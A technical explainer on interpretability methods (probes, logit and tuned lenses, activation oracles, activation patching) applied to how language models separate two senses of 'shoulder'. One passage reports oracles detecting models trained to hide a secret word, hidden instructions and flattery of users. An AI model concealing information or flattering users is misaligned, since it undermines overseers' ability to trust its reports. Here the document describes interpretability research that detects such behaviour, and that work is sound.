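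Running the same method on the vectors from before the first layer checks the choice of sentences. At that stage, the vector at "shoulder" is a row of the lookup table, so it is the same in every sentence. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position in the sentence, so both groups of sentences need the same mix of positions.) If the method still does better than guessing, the choice of sentences is flawed.

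### Averaging the vectors of each sense

The simplest method needs only averages. If e₁ to e_N are the vectors at "shoulder" in N training sentences about bodies, then

μ(body) = (e₁ + e₂ + ... + e_N) / N,

and μ(road) is the same kind of average for sentences about roads. A new vector gets the sense whose average has the higher cosine with it.

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, applied this to every layer of several encoder models, the family that includes BERT. They took labelled sentences from SemCor and from the Oxford Dictionary of English (ODE), and kept only senses with at least five examples. They computed the averages from 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. These are some of the F1 scores on SemCor, in per cent:

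| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | 41.8 | 67.9 | 69.7 | 68.1 |
| RoBERTa | 49.1 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 65.6 |
| ELECTRA | 48.2 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 67.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.0 | 71.1 | 69.6 | 55.2 |

DeBERTa-v3 did best, peaking at layers 7 and 8, about 15 points above its output layer. On the ODE, it scored 90.5% at layer 7 and 75.9% at the output. BERT and RoBERTa peaked at layer 10 or 11. Teglia and colleagues connect this difference with training. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, while ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learned to detect words that a second model had swapped in. DeBERTa-v3's last layer only has to prepare a yes-or-no answer about each word, and may lose detail about meaning. But ELECTRA has the same task and lost only three points between its best layer and its last, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

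The 71% score comes from a hard test, because SemCor uses WordNet's very fine senses. The words tested had 2.8 senses on average, and guessing would score about 35% if every sense had equally many test sentences. Coarser distinctions, such as the one between the two shoulders, are easier. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2024) tested homonyms in *Analyzing Homonymy Disambiguation Capabilities of Pretrained Language Models*, and Teglia and colleagues put the best accuracy there at 95%, again without extra training of the models.

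The later layers of DeBERTa-v3 also seem to add little to disambiguation. When Teglia and colleagues put a classifier on layer 7 and trained the shortened model for the task, it scored 79.5%, the same as the full twelve-layer version.

These models are all bidirectional, so the layer numbers don't carry over to GPT-2 or Llama, whose last layer also has a different function, which is to predict the token after "shoulder".

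### Why a high cosine can mean little

Cosine similarity can be high even for unrelated words, because in many models all vectors share a large component in a few coordinates. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that two randomly chosen words had an average cosine close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer. In 2021, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates accounted for much of the cosine in several models.

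Three invented vectors at "shoulder" show the damage. The first two coordinates are large and have nothing to do with the sense, and the third is 2 for "body" and -2 for "road":

- first sentence about a body: (20, 0, 2)
- second sentence about a body: (16, 12, 2)
- sentence about a road: (20, 0, -2)

All three vectors have the same length, √404, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 404. The cosine is 324/404, or 0.80, between the two body vectors, and 396/404, or 0.98, between the first body vector and the road vector. By this measure the first body vector is closer to the road vector than to the other body vector, although the third coordinate separates the two senses perfectly.

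A common remedy is to subtract each coordinate's average over many texts and divide by its typical spread, so that no coordinate dominates just because its values are large. It also helps to compare the cosines of same-sense pairs with those of different-sense pairs, rather than interpret either alone. In the SemCor vectors of DeBERTa-v3, the gap between the two averages grew from 0.03 at layer 1 to 0.13 at layer 7. Both averages fell, from 0.83 to 0.61 for same-sense pairs and from 0.80 to 0.48 for different-sense pairs, so the same-sense average alone would have made the senses look less coherent at layer 7.

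Teglia and colleagues use the same comparison to explain why the ODE gave much higher scores than SemCor. They conclude that the dictionary's example sentences are more uniform, because pairs with different senses have an average cosine of only 0.18 at layer 7. That figure looks too low. At layer 1, where the vectors still depend mostly on the word itself, the ODE average is 0.83 for pairs with the same sense and 0.26 for pairs with different senses. With a gap that wide, choosing the nearest average should almost always give the right sense, but it did so only 73% of the time. The ODE's different-sense average is also between 0.32 and 0.38 times SemCor's in every layer. The ODE words have 2.9 senses on average, so an extra division by the number of senses, made only for the ODE, would produce roughly this pattern. If the ODE's different-sense averages should be three times as large, the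 gap at layer 7 is about 0.16 instead of 0.51. The dictionary's examples may still be somewhat more uniform, since their same-sense average at that layer is 0.69, against 0.61 in SemCor.

### Invented words with known senses

Another drawback of natural text is that annotators may divide a word's meanings differently from the model. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, avoided this by inventing homonyms. In a collection of cooking recipes, they replaced both "structure" and "marmalade" with "structalade", so the original text recorded the true sense of every occurrence. In a collection of simple children's stories, they replaced both "decide" and "shoulder" with "decoulder". They also invented category words for pairs with similar meanings, such as "papango" for mango and papaya. Each collection had fifty homonyms and fifty category words of this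 kind.

They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each with six layers and a residual stream of 384 numbers. To test disambiguation, they used models whose training text kept half of the original words, so both "structalade" and "marmalade" occurred.

The test compared sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one", which leaves the sense open, and "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade", which settles it. Because the clue comes after the invented word, Regneri and colleagues took the vector at the end of the sentence. For an invented word with the original words 1 and 2, they computed

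shift = ½ [cos(x₁, y₁) - cos(x₀, y₁) + cos(x₂, y₂) - cos(x₀, y₂)].

Here x₀ is the vector for the open sentence with the invented word, and x₁ and x₂ are the vectors when the sentence names original word 1 or 2 as the clue. y₁ and y₂ are the vectors for the open sentence with original word 1 or 2 in place of the invented one ("This is another marmalade, like the other one"). A positive shift means the clue moved the vector for the "structalade" sentence towards the vector for the sentence with the right original word.

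The activations for the invented homonyms shifted in the middle layers, but those for the category words did not shift at all, even when the sentence compared a papango to a mango. Regneri and colleagues suggest that a model always has to choose between a homonym's meanings, but does not have to narrow the meaning of a general word if nothing later depends on the difference.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that the sentences behind x₁ and y₁ both contain "marmalade". That could make their vectors more alike without any disambiguation. The category words are a partial control, because their sentences share a word in the same way but their vectors did not shift. But as Regneri and colleagues acknowledge, "mango" and "papaya" are so similar that there may have been little room for a measurable shift. A better control would mention marmalade without implying that a structalade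 is one, as in "This is another structalade, unlike the marmalade".

When a sentence did not make the sense clear, the vectors for invented homonyms were closer to the more frequent original word. This is some evidence for the "default sense" that a model would have to fall back on when the clue comes late or not at all.

### Training a probe

Averages give every coordinate a say in proportion to how far apart the two averages are, even if that coordinate is mostly noise. A linear probe can learn which coordinates to trust. It computes

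p(body | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w · h + b))),

where h is the vector at "shoulder", w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the average of -log p(correct sense) as small as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself stays fixed.

In a made-up example with two coordinates, the probe has w = (2, -1) and b = 0. If the pain sentence gives h = (1.5, 0.5), then w · h is 2.5 and the probe assigns "body" a probability of 92%. If the road sentence gives h = (-0.5, 1), then w · h is -2 and the probability of "body" is 12%.

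A probe can be more accurate than choosing the nearer average because it can give less weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose the average vector is (1, 1) for "body" and (-1, -1) for "road", and that within each sense the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second a standard deviation of 4. If the noise is normally distributed, choosing the nearer average weighs both coordinates equally and is right 69% of the time, while a probe trained to ignore the second coordinate is right 98% of the time.

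With 4,096 coordinates and 200 training sentences, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. So only its accuracy on new sentences counts, and how those sentences differ from the training sentences matters a great deal.

| Training sentences | Test sentences | What a high score would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| "painful", "bruised", "gravel" and "paved" before "shoulder" | other sentences with the same four clues | memory of whole sentences |
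| the same | "dislocated" and "muddy" before "shoulder" | a memorised list of clue words |
| "mouth", "foot" and "neck", as body parts and otherwise | "shoulder" in both senses | a direction that works for one word only |

Splitting the sentences at random gives only the test in the first row. If attention has merely copied "painful" into the vector at "shoulder", a probe can pass that test by learning that "painful" goes with the label "body". Keeping the test set's clue words out of the training set makes this harder, though a probe could still use the fact that "painful" and "dislocated" are both medical. Keeping the ambiguous word out of the training set requires a label that applies to several words, such as "part of a body or not", and so tests for something more general than a sense of "shoulder". None of these tests rules out a probe that relies on the topic of the sentence. Ruling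 that out requires trap sentences in the test set, like the one with the surgeon, the nurse and the patient on the gravel shoulder.

An older study, *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024), shows how a train-test split can go wrong. Vijayakumar and colleagues trained linear probes on BERT with the usual 80-20 split. On short sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", the probes recovered most information about senses from the middle and upper layers. On a set with only one sentence per sense, they did very poorly. The paper considers several possible causes, including BERT's training text and the uneven directions of its vectors. The split alone would be enough to explain the result, because when a sense's only sentence is in the test set, the probe has had no example of that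 sense in training.

On their larger set, the probes scored about the same in every layer. This is also suspicious, because the senses should become easier to separate as context accumulates across layers. Vijayakumar and colleagues attribute the flat scores to the size of the set and to unequal numbers of sentences per sense. A probe that usually predicts the most common label would score the same in every layer.

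### What the probe learned by itself

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's success is its own work. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label fixed wherever the word occurred. Nothing about language predicts such labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which. They called the difference

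selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task.

The original control doesn't work for a single ambiguous word, because "shoulder" would have the same random label in every sentence. The random labels can instead be given to the clues. "Painful" and "gravel" might get label A, and "bruised" and "paved" label B, in both the training and the test sentences. As an invented example, suppose a large probe scores 95% on the real senses and 90% on these random groups, while a smaller one scores 92% and 60%. The smaller probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 32 points, compared with 5 for the large probe. Its result is therefore better evidence that the two senses are arranged simply in the vector. The large probe can evidently memorize a label for each clue.

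Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be simple. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that the best probe for measuring how much information a vector contains is the most accurate one, however complicated. They also pointed out that a vector can't contain more information about a label than the sentence from which the model computed it. A powerful enough probe could work out the sense itself from a copy of "painful" in the vector. For "shoulder", how easily the sense can be read matters more than whether it can be read at all, because the next layer can use only simple operations to read it.

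Training the same probe at other positions is also useful. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) tracked how RoBERTa's vectors changed as they added words one at a time to sentences that at first mislead the reader about their structure. A classifier could recognise these sentences even from the vector of the first word. So information about a whole sentence can turn up almost anywhere in an encoder, and at any later word in a left-to-right model. A good score at "shoulder" would therefore be more informative if the score at the following comma were worse.

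### Reading the vector with the model's own output step

A third method needs no labels. In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied the model's output step to earlier layers, which gives the logit lens:

z_ℓ = U · N(h_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, N is the final normalisation, U is the output matrix and z_ℓ holds a score for every token. The idea is plausible because each layer only adds to the stream, so an early version of the answer may already be in the form that the output step expects.

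At the final "the" of the pain sentence, the lens can show the layer from which "body" outscores "road". It is less informative at "shoulder" itself, because the model is predicting the next token there, which is a comma in both sentences. The sense might still show indirectly through other words. "Blade" is likely after "painful shoulder" and unlikely after "gravel shoulder", so its score may differ between the sentences even if "body" and "road" rank low in both.

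The lens also has a more basic problem in early layers, where the tokens it favours often make no sense or merely repeat the current word. In some model families, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the results are poor through much of the network. This is probably because the layers don't all use the same directions to represent the same thing. Suppose the output matrix scores "body" by the weights (1, 0) and "road" by (-1, 0). A middle layer has the vector (0, 2) in the pain sentence and (0, -2) in the road sentence, and later layers turn these into (2, 0) and (-2, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives both words a score of zero in the middle layer, in both sentences, although the two vectors point in opposite directions.

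In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to correct this. It adds a trained translation for each layer,

z_ℓ = U · N(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ),

and chooses the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the resulting probabilities q match the model's final probabilities p as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)), with the sum over all tokens t.

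In the example, A_ℓ would learn to turn (0, 2) into (2, 0), and "body" would then outscore "road" by 4 points. The translation is trained without sense labels, so it can't memorise them. But in Llama 3.1 8B each A_ℓ would have nearly 17 million entries, and it learns to predict the model's final output. It may therefore produce a result that the model itself computes only in later layers.

Both lenses tie the vector at "shoulder" to the token right after it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a lens that also covers later tokens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), this Jacobian lens measures the causal effect of an activation on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, its entries would give how much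 each token's score rises when one coordinate of the vector rises slightly. If J is the average of these matrices and h is the vector, the product Jh ranks words by how much h generally raises the model's chance of producing them. Such a lens could in principle show "body" at "shoulder", even though the next token is a comma.

The average may also hide an effect that is strong in only a few contexts. A body-part vector at "shoulder" might raise the score of "body" a lot after a phrase like "which is part of the" and hardly at all elsewhere. Most texts contain no such phrase, so the average effect would be small.

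Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call the representations they find in this way the J-space, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for conscious access in the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Consciousness is not relevant to "shoulder", but if most of a model's processing lies outside the J-space, as MindBlog's summary says, a probe might read a sense of the word that the model could not report. That would fit the earlier result of Karamolegkou and colleagues, whose probes detected ambiguity that the models failed to identify when asked.

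### Having a model describe the vector

A lens gives only a ranked list of tokens. Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, can produce whole phrases from a vector by inserting it into a second prompt. That prompt might briefly define a few words and end with a placeholder. The researcher replaces the activation at the placeholder with the vector from "shoulder", and the model continues the text. If this works, the model writes a definition such as "joint between the arm and the body" for the pain sentence and "strip along the edge of a road" for the road sentence.

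Nothing in ordinary training prepares a model for such a transplant. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, therefore fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation and a question in plain English, for example whether the word refers to a part of the body. After the second layer, they add the vector v from the original model to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder:

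h' = h + |h| · v / |v|.

Dividing by |v| makes the insertion as strong as h, whichever layer v came from. It also means an oracle receives only the direction of v, so it cannot distinguish two activations that differ only in length.

The training set had about a million examples. The oracles learned to answer questions about a model's instructions, to classify texts (by sentiment, for example), and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training an oracle based on Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on a single high-end chip. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, while the best earlier method that used the model's internals, a method based on the logit lens, named it in 4%. For instructions hidden in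 code, the oracle succeeded in 59% of cases and the best earlier method in 52%.

An oracle that is wrong about a secret word 79% of the time is unreliable, though that task is much harder than telling the two shoulders apart. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles typically err by inventing specific details or by giving answers too vague to be proved wrong. With better training questions, activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger insertion, the score for avoiding invented details rose to 84.6%, but the score for being specific rose only from 0.08 to 0.21, where zero is chance.

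Answers are more reliable when repeated attempts agree. On a version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. The agreed answer was right in 94.3% of these, but they made up only 19.4% of all cases, so the filter discarded about three-fifths of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones.

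Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question. In a test on whether a model was flattering its user, one such oracle was right only half the time, but in 83% of pairs with one case of flattery and one without, its score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for the flattery. To ask an oracle about "shoulder", one should therefore compare this relative score for the pain sentence and the road sentence and ignore the literal answers.

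The most serious problem is what Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the original words from the activation and then answer from those words. If the vector at "shoulder" contains a copy of "painful", the oracle can recover "painful shoulder" and infer that this is a body part. Its answer would be right even if the original model had not combined the two words. A large probe can also use copied clues in this way, but the problem is worse with an oracle because it is a complete language model that can interpret English very well.

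Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, combine two language models. A verbalizer V turns an activation h into text, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains both together to make R(V(h)) as close to h as possible. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Training therefore uses the quality of the reconstruction as a proxy for accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative over training.

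An empty or generic description would fail this check, because it would not allow a good reconstruction. But a description that simply repeats "He checked the painful shoulder" might lead to an excellent reconstruction without showing whether the model has settled the sense. A description can also pass while omitting the sense. In the three-coordinate example, the coordinate for the sense contributes 4 of the 404 units of squared length, so a reconstruction without it could still recover 99% of the vector. Subtracting the average vector first would make the omission worsen the reconstruction more. For "shoulder", another useful test would be to change "body part" to "roadside" in the description and see whether the reconstructed vector moves towards those from real sentences about roads.

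### Information that nothing uses

Even if one of these methods separated the two senses cleanly, it would not show how the model chooses between "body" and "road". Suppose the stream at "shoulder" is (3, 2) in the pain sentence and (3, -2) in the road sentence, and every later component that reads from this position gives the second coordinate a weight of zero. Averages and probes would separate the senses perfectly, and an oracle might describe each one correctly. Yet setting the second coordinate to zero would not change the prediction at the final "the", because the model would have carried the information from "painful" or "gravel" there by another route.

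The Jacobian lens comes closest to avoiding this, since it measures effects on the output. But it averages those effects over other texts, and a direction that usually affects what a model writes may have no effect in the pain sentence. Testing this requires changing the vector at "shoulder" while the model processes that sentence and measuring how the probabilities of "body" and "road" change.

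## Does the model use the difference that can be read?

The simplest way to test whether a model uses an activation is to remove it, which is called ablation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts. Either can remove much more than the word's sense. The vector at "shoulder" may also encode that the word is a noun or that the text is English, so if "body" loses its lead after an ablation, losing any of this information could be the cause.

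*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends, in most cases, replacing the activation with one from a similar sentence. This is called activation patching. The choice of the other sentence determines what the experiment tests. For example, to study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher could use activations from "The Louvre is in" to trace information about the landmark, or from an Italian translation to trace information about the language. The pain and road sentences differ only in the clue, so patching between them traces the clue and whatever the model derives from it.

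### Copying one activation across

A patching experiment needs three runs of the model. To test the vector at "shoulder" after layer 10, for example:

1. Run the model on the pain sentence and save that vector.
2. Run it on the road sentence without any change.
3. Run it on the road sentence again, but overwrite the vector at "shoulder" after layer 10 with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.

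Each run gives a score difference at the final "the",

D = z(body) - z(road).

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the effect of the patch by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

patching score = (D(patched) - D(road)) / (D(pain) - D(road)).

Suppose D is 3 in the pain sentence, -2 in the road sentence and 1 in the patched run. The patch has then moved D by 3 of the 5 points between the road sentence and the pain sentence, so the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on D, and a score of 1 means it brought D to its value in the pain sentence.

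Probabilities would be a less even measure, because two extra points for one word raise its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. A drawback of D is that it covers just two words, while the model might give higher scores to others, such as "arm" or "highway". *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) avoids a similar problem by adding up the probabilities of many continuations that fit each reading. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how models assemble words from pieces, applies the same kind of normalised score to the similarity between two internal vectors instead of to the output.

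Patching also works in the other direction, from the road sentence into the pain sentence, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results can be very different. Suppose two attention heads carry the clue, and the model favours "body" if at least one of them indicates a body part. Copying one head's output from the pain sentence into the road sentence is then enough to produce "body". Copying one head's output in the opposite direction doesn't change the answer, because the other head still indicates a body part. If the model favours "body" only if both heads indicate a body part, the results are reversed. Patching into the road sentence therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient for "body", and patching into the pain sentence tests whether it is necessary.

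An unchanged output is not enough to conclude that the relevant information was somewhere else, because a head whose signal is necessary but not sufficient would also leave the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, nevertheless treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere.

### What the three procedures predict

Repeating the experiment at every layer and several positions shows which positions carry the clue's influence at each layer. The results before the first layer and after the last are the same for any left-to-right model. Before the first layer, the sentences differ only at the clue, so copying the vector for "painful" turns the road sentence into the pain sentence and scores 1. Patches at "shoulder" and the final "the" change nothing and score 0. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at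 the final "the", so a patch there scores 1 and a patch anywhere else scores 0.

Only the model's intermediate layers can show whether it settles the sense at the word itself, relies on the topic, or goes straight from the clue to the output.

| Procedure | Score at "painful" / "gravel" | Score at "shoulder" | Score at the final "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense settled at the word | falls once "shoulder" has received the clue | high in the middle layers | rises once it has received the sense from "shoulder" |
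| Topic | falls once the final "the" has gathered the topic | near 0 in every layer | rises as the score at the clue falls |
| Shortcut | falls once the final "the" has received the clue | near 0 in every layer | rises as the score at the clue falls |

A model that combines "gravel" and "shoulder" only at the final "the" would also score near 0 at "shoulder". Patching can therefore distinguish it from a model that determines the sense early, which no set of trap sentences could do.

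But this pair of sentences can't separate topic from shortcut. That takes a pair with the same clue and different topics, such as a surgeon, a nurse and a patient on the gravel shoulder in one sentence and a driver, a mechanic and a cyclist in the other. If the model goes by topic, copying the vectors for the medical people into the other sentence should raise "body". If it takes the shortcut from "gravel", they should make little difference. (The normalised score may be useless here, since the two unpatched runs could give nearly the same D, so one would look at the change in points.)

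A high score at "shoulder" doesn't prove that the vector there represents a sense, either. The vector might hold only a copy of "painful" that gets passed on to the last position. One way to check is to run "He checked the painful decision, which is part of the" and copy the vector at "decision" into the road sentence at "shoulder". If that raises "body" about as much as the vector from "painful shoulder" does, the position probably only passes "painful" along.

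Real models can carry the same kind of information through different positions in the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a search of this kind for the information that makes a model's next line rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patches worked at the last word of the first line until about layer 30, and at the line break after that. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, they kept working at the last word and did almost nothing at the line break. So a result for "shoulder" in one model might not hold for another.

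### Patching ambiguous words in three models

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested ambiguous words in three left-to-right models: GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They used homonyms such as "bank" and words such as "mouse" that have gained a newer, related meaning. They started with 190 sentence pairs for the homonyms and 97 for the other words, and dropped pairs that failed their checks.

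This left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 of the others for measuring distances, depending on the model. For patching, the word also had to be at the same position in both sentences, and the model's next-word predictions had to differ clearly. That left 66 homonym pairs and 25 of the others in GPT-2, 74 and 32 in Llama, and 86 and 36 in Qwen.

They recorded the vector at the ambiguous word in both sentences and computed the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine. Then they copied the whole vector from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten likeliest next tokens matched those of the sentence it came from. These are the results for homonyms:

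| Model | Cosine distance in early, middle and late layers | Share of the top ten tokens that match after patching in early, middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.78, 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.31, 0.76, 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.24, 0.68, 0.95 |

The patching figures are averages over the two directions, which gave similar results. The other words gave nearly the same pattern. In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and closer together in the late ones, although in Qwen the distance rose again in the final layer. But when Scott and colleagues applied the output step at each layer (the logit lens), the predictions diverged most in the late layers. They conclude that late vectors still determine the output, even though cosine similarity shows less and less of the difference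 between the senses.

The paper's example of a patching pair, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", seems to undermine the experiment. The clue comes after "bank", so a left-to-right model has the same vector for that word in both sentences, and swapping the vectors can't change anything.

Fortunately, the published list of patching sentences does not contain this pair. For "bank" it has "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", which both have a clue before the word. Only two pairs on the list, for "follow" and "viral", have the same words before the ambiguous word, and apparently no model's final set included either. The list for measuring distances has three such pairs, for "pen", "cast" and "crane", too few to matter among about 160.

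A more common problem in that list is that the clue comes after the ambiguous word. One pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". When the model processes "bank", it has not yet received "river" or "money", so most of the distance at that word must come from other differences between the sentences' openings.

The late-layer patching result is also much weaker than it looks. Scott and colleagues patched only the vector at the ambiguous word, and the effect approached a perfect match by the last layer. They must have read the prediction at that same word, because at a later word the effect would have faded to nothing by the last layer. The final vector at the patched word alone determines the next token predicted there, so patching in the last layers is guaranteed to succeed, whatever the vector represents.

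Patching the middle layers is more informative, because the later layers could still have used the original context before the word. In the sentence about money, for example, "local" was still there after the vector from "steep bank" replaced the one at "bank". Yet with middle-layer patches, about 68 to 78% of the top ten tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector. (Early-layer patches, at 24 to 34%, had roughly no effect, since pairs could share up to 40% of these tokens before any patch.) So by the middle layers, the vector at the word holds much of the context that the model uses to predict the next token.

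That context may be the word's part of speech rather than its sense. In about 60 of the roughly 90 homonym pairs that at least one model kept, the word also changes part of speech, as in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". A model can predict different words after "arm" just by distinguishing the noun from the verb.

Scott and colleagues checked whether word order alone could explain the distances. They compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in Llama's middle layers was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the homonyms. But they ran this control only on the distances in Llama, not on the patching. The reordered sentences also share nearly all their words, unlike the homonym sentences, which share few. A better comparison would use one sense of a word in two different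 contexts, such as "steep bank" and "grassy bank".

The contrast between shrinking distances and diverging predictions may have nothing to do with meaning. Cosine doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, but length can change the scores and therefore the probabilities. Suppose the only two tokens are "body" and "road", and "body" scores one point higher than "road" in one sentence and one point lower in the other. The KL divergence between the predictions is 0.46. If both vectors become ten times as long and nothing rescales them, their cosine stays the same but the divergence rises to about 10.

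Scott and colleagues describe a lens that applies the output matrix directly, without the final normalisation that the models use to remove differences in vector length. In GPT-2, their average divergence rose from 2.1 in early layers to 16.5 in late ones. A value of 16.5 means that words likely after one use of an ambiguous word were typically more than ten million times less likely after the other, which is implausible for ordinary predictions. Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow longer from layer to layer, and this may account for much of the rise.

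In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at one layer and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts remained in later layers. In GPT-2, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the distance between the vectors, while zeroing a late one removed about a tenth. In Qwen, zeroing removed all of the distance until about layer 30, but only about 5% in late layers. In Llama, zeroing at any depth removed 4 to 14% of the distance but 95 to 100% of the difference in predictions. They found no architectural reason for this. Zeroing the stream removes everything that earlier layers wrote there, including the word itself, so these losses are weak evidence of which layers process the word's sense.

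None of this shows whether a model uses the vector at "shoulder" to choose "body" seven tokens later. The next token after "shoulder" is a comma in both sentences, so Scott and colleagues' measure would reveal very little there. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) describes a more suitable experiment. One sentence mentioned "France" twice in different contexts, and another left the context of "France" ambiguous. Copying the vector from either mention into the ambiguous sentence made the continuation that fit that mention more likely. So the vector for a repeated word can contain information about its context that affects what the model writes later. This has not yet been shown for the senses of a word like "shoulder".

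### How a patch can mislead

Some patches raise the score by damaging the model. In the worked example, D was -2 in the road sentence and 3 in the pain sentence. If a patch scrambled the vector so badly that "body" and "road" ended up with equal scores, D would be 0 and the patching score would be 0.4, even though the patch had added no information about bodies. Checking whether "body" gained probability or "road" only lost it helps detect such damage. One can also copy in a vector from an unrelated sentence, which should score close to 0 if the original result was genuine.

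An important component can also look useless because others take over when it fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a small formula,

y = x + f(x, u),

where u is the value that the input calls for, x is one component's contribution and f is the response of later components. Suppose u is 3 points in favour of "body". In the case of self-repair, f is 0 as long as x is 3, and becomes 3 when an ablation sets x to 0. The total stays at 3. In the case of erasure, f is always -x, so the total is 0 with or without the component. Ablation has no effect in either case, even though the component supplied the whole answer in one and contributed nothing in the other.

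Real backups are usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that they restore about 0.7 of the lost effect, so removing a head that adds 3 points would lower D by only about 0.9. That drop is still visible, but it understates the head's role. One remedy is to patch the head and its suspected backups together. Another is path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another. Joint patches need care, because Zhang and Nanda found that patching several neighbouring MLP blocks at once typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects.

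Zeros, averages and random noise can also put a model into states that no real text produces. Zhang and Nanda tested noise on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Some heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary", but with noise added to the second "John", they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the signals from an earlier group of heads recovered only about half of the model's preference for "Mary" (0.49). The same repair recovered all of it (1.04) when the researchers had replaced that name with another instead of adding noise to it.

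Matched sentences like the pain and road pair avoid much of this trouble. But the patched run still mixes the two, with a body-part vector at "shoulder" right after "gravel". A useful control is to copy the vector from "bruised shoulder" into the pain sentence. If D changes a lot, patching itself is disruptive.

The most deceptive case arises when researchers patch a single direction in a vector, such as one that a probe has found. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates it with three neurons, and a version for "shoulder" might look like this. The neurons have the values (1, 0, 1) in the pain sentence and (-1, 0, -1) in the road sentence, and the model computes

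D = 2 × (neuron 2) + (neuron 3).

D is therefore 1 in the pain sentence and -1 in the road sentence. The model doesn't use neuron 1, and neuron 2 is always inactive, so the model tells the two sentences apart using only neuron 3.

Suppose we now patch the road sentence along the direction that mixes neurons 1 and 2 equally, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The pain sentence has the value 1/√2 along this direction and the road sentence has -1/√2. Replacing the road value with the pain value adds (1, 1, 0) to the road vector, which becomes (0, 1, -1). D is now 2 - 1 = 1, as in the pain sentence, so the patching score is 1, even though the patch did not change neuron 3. The patch gets this result by activating neuron 2, which neither sentence activates on its own.

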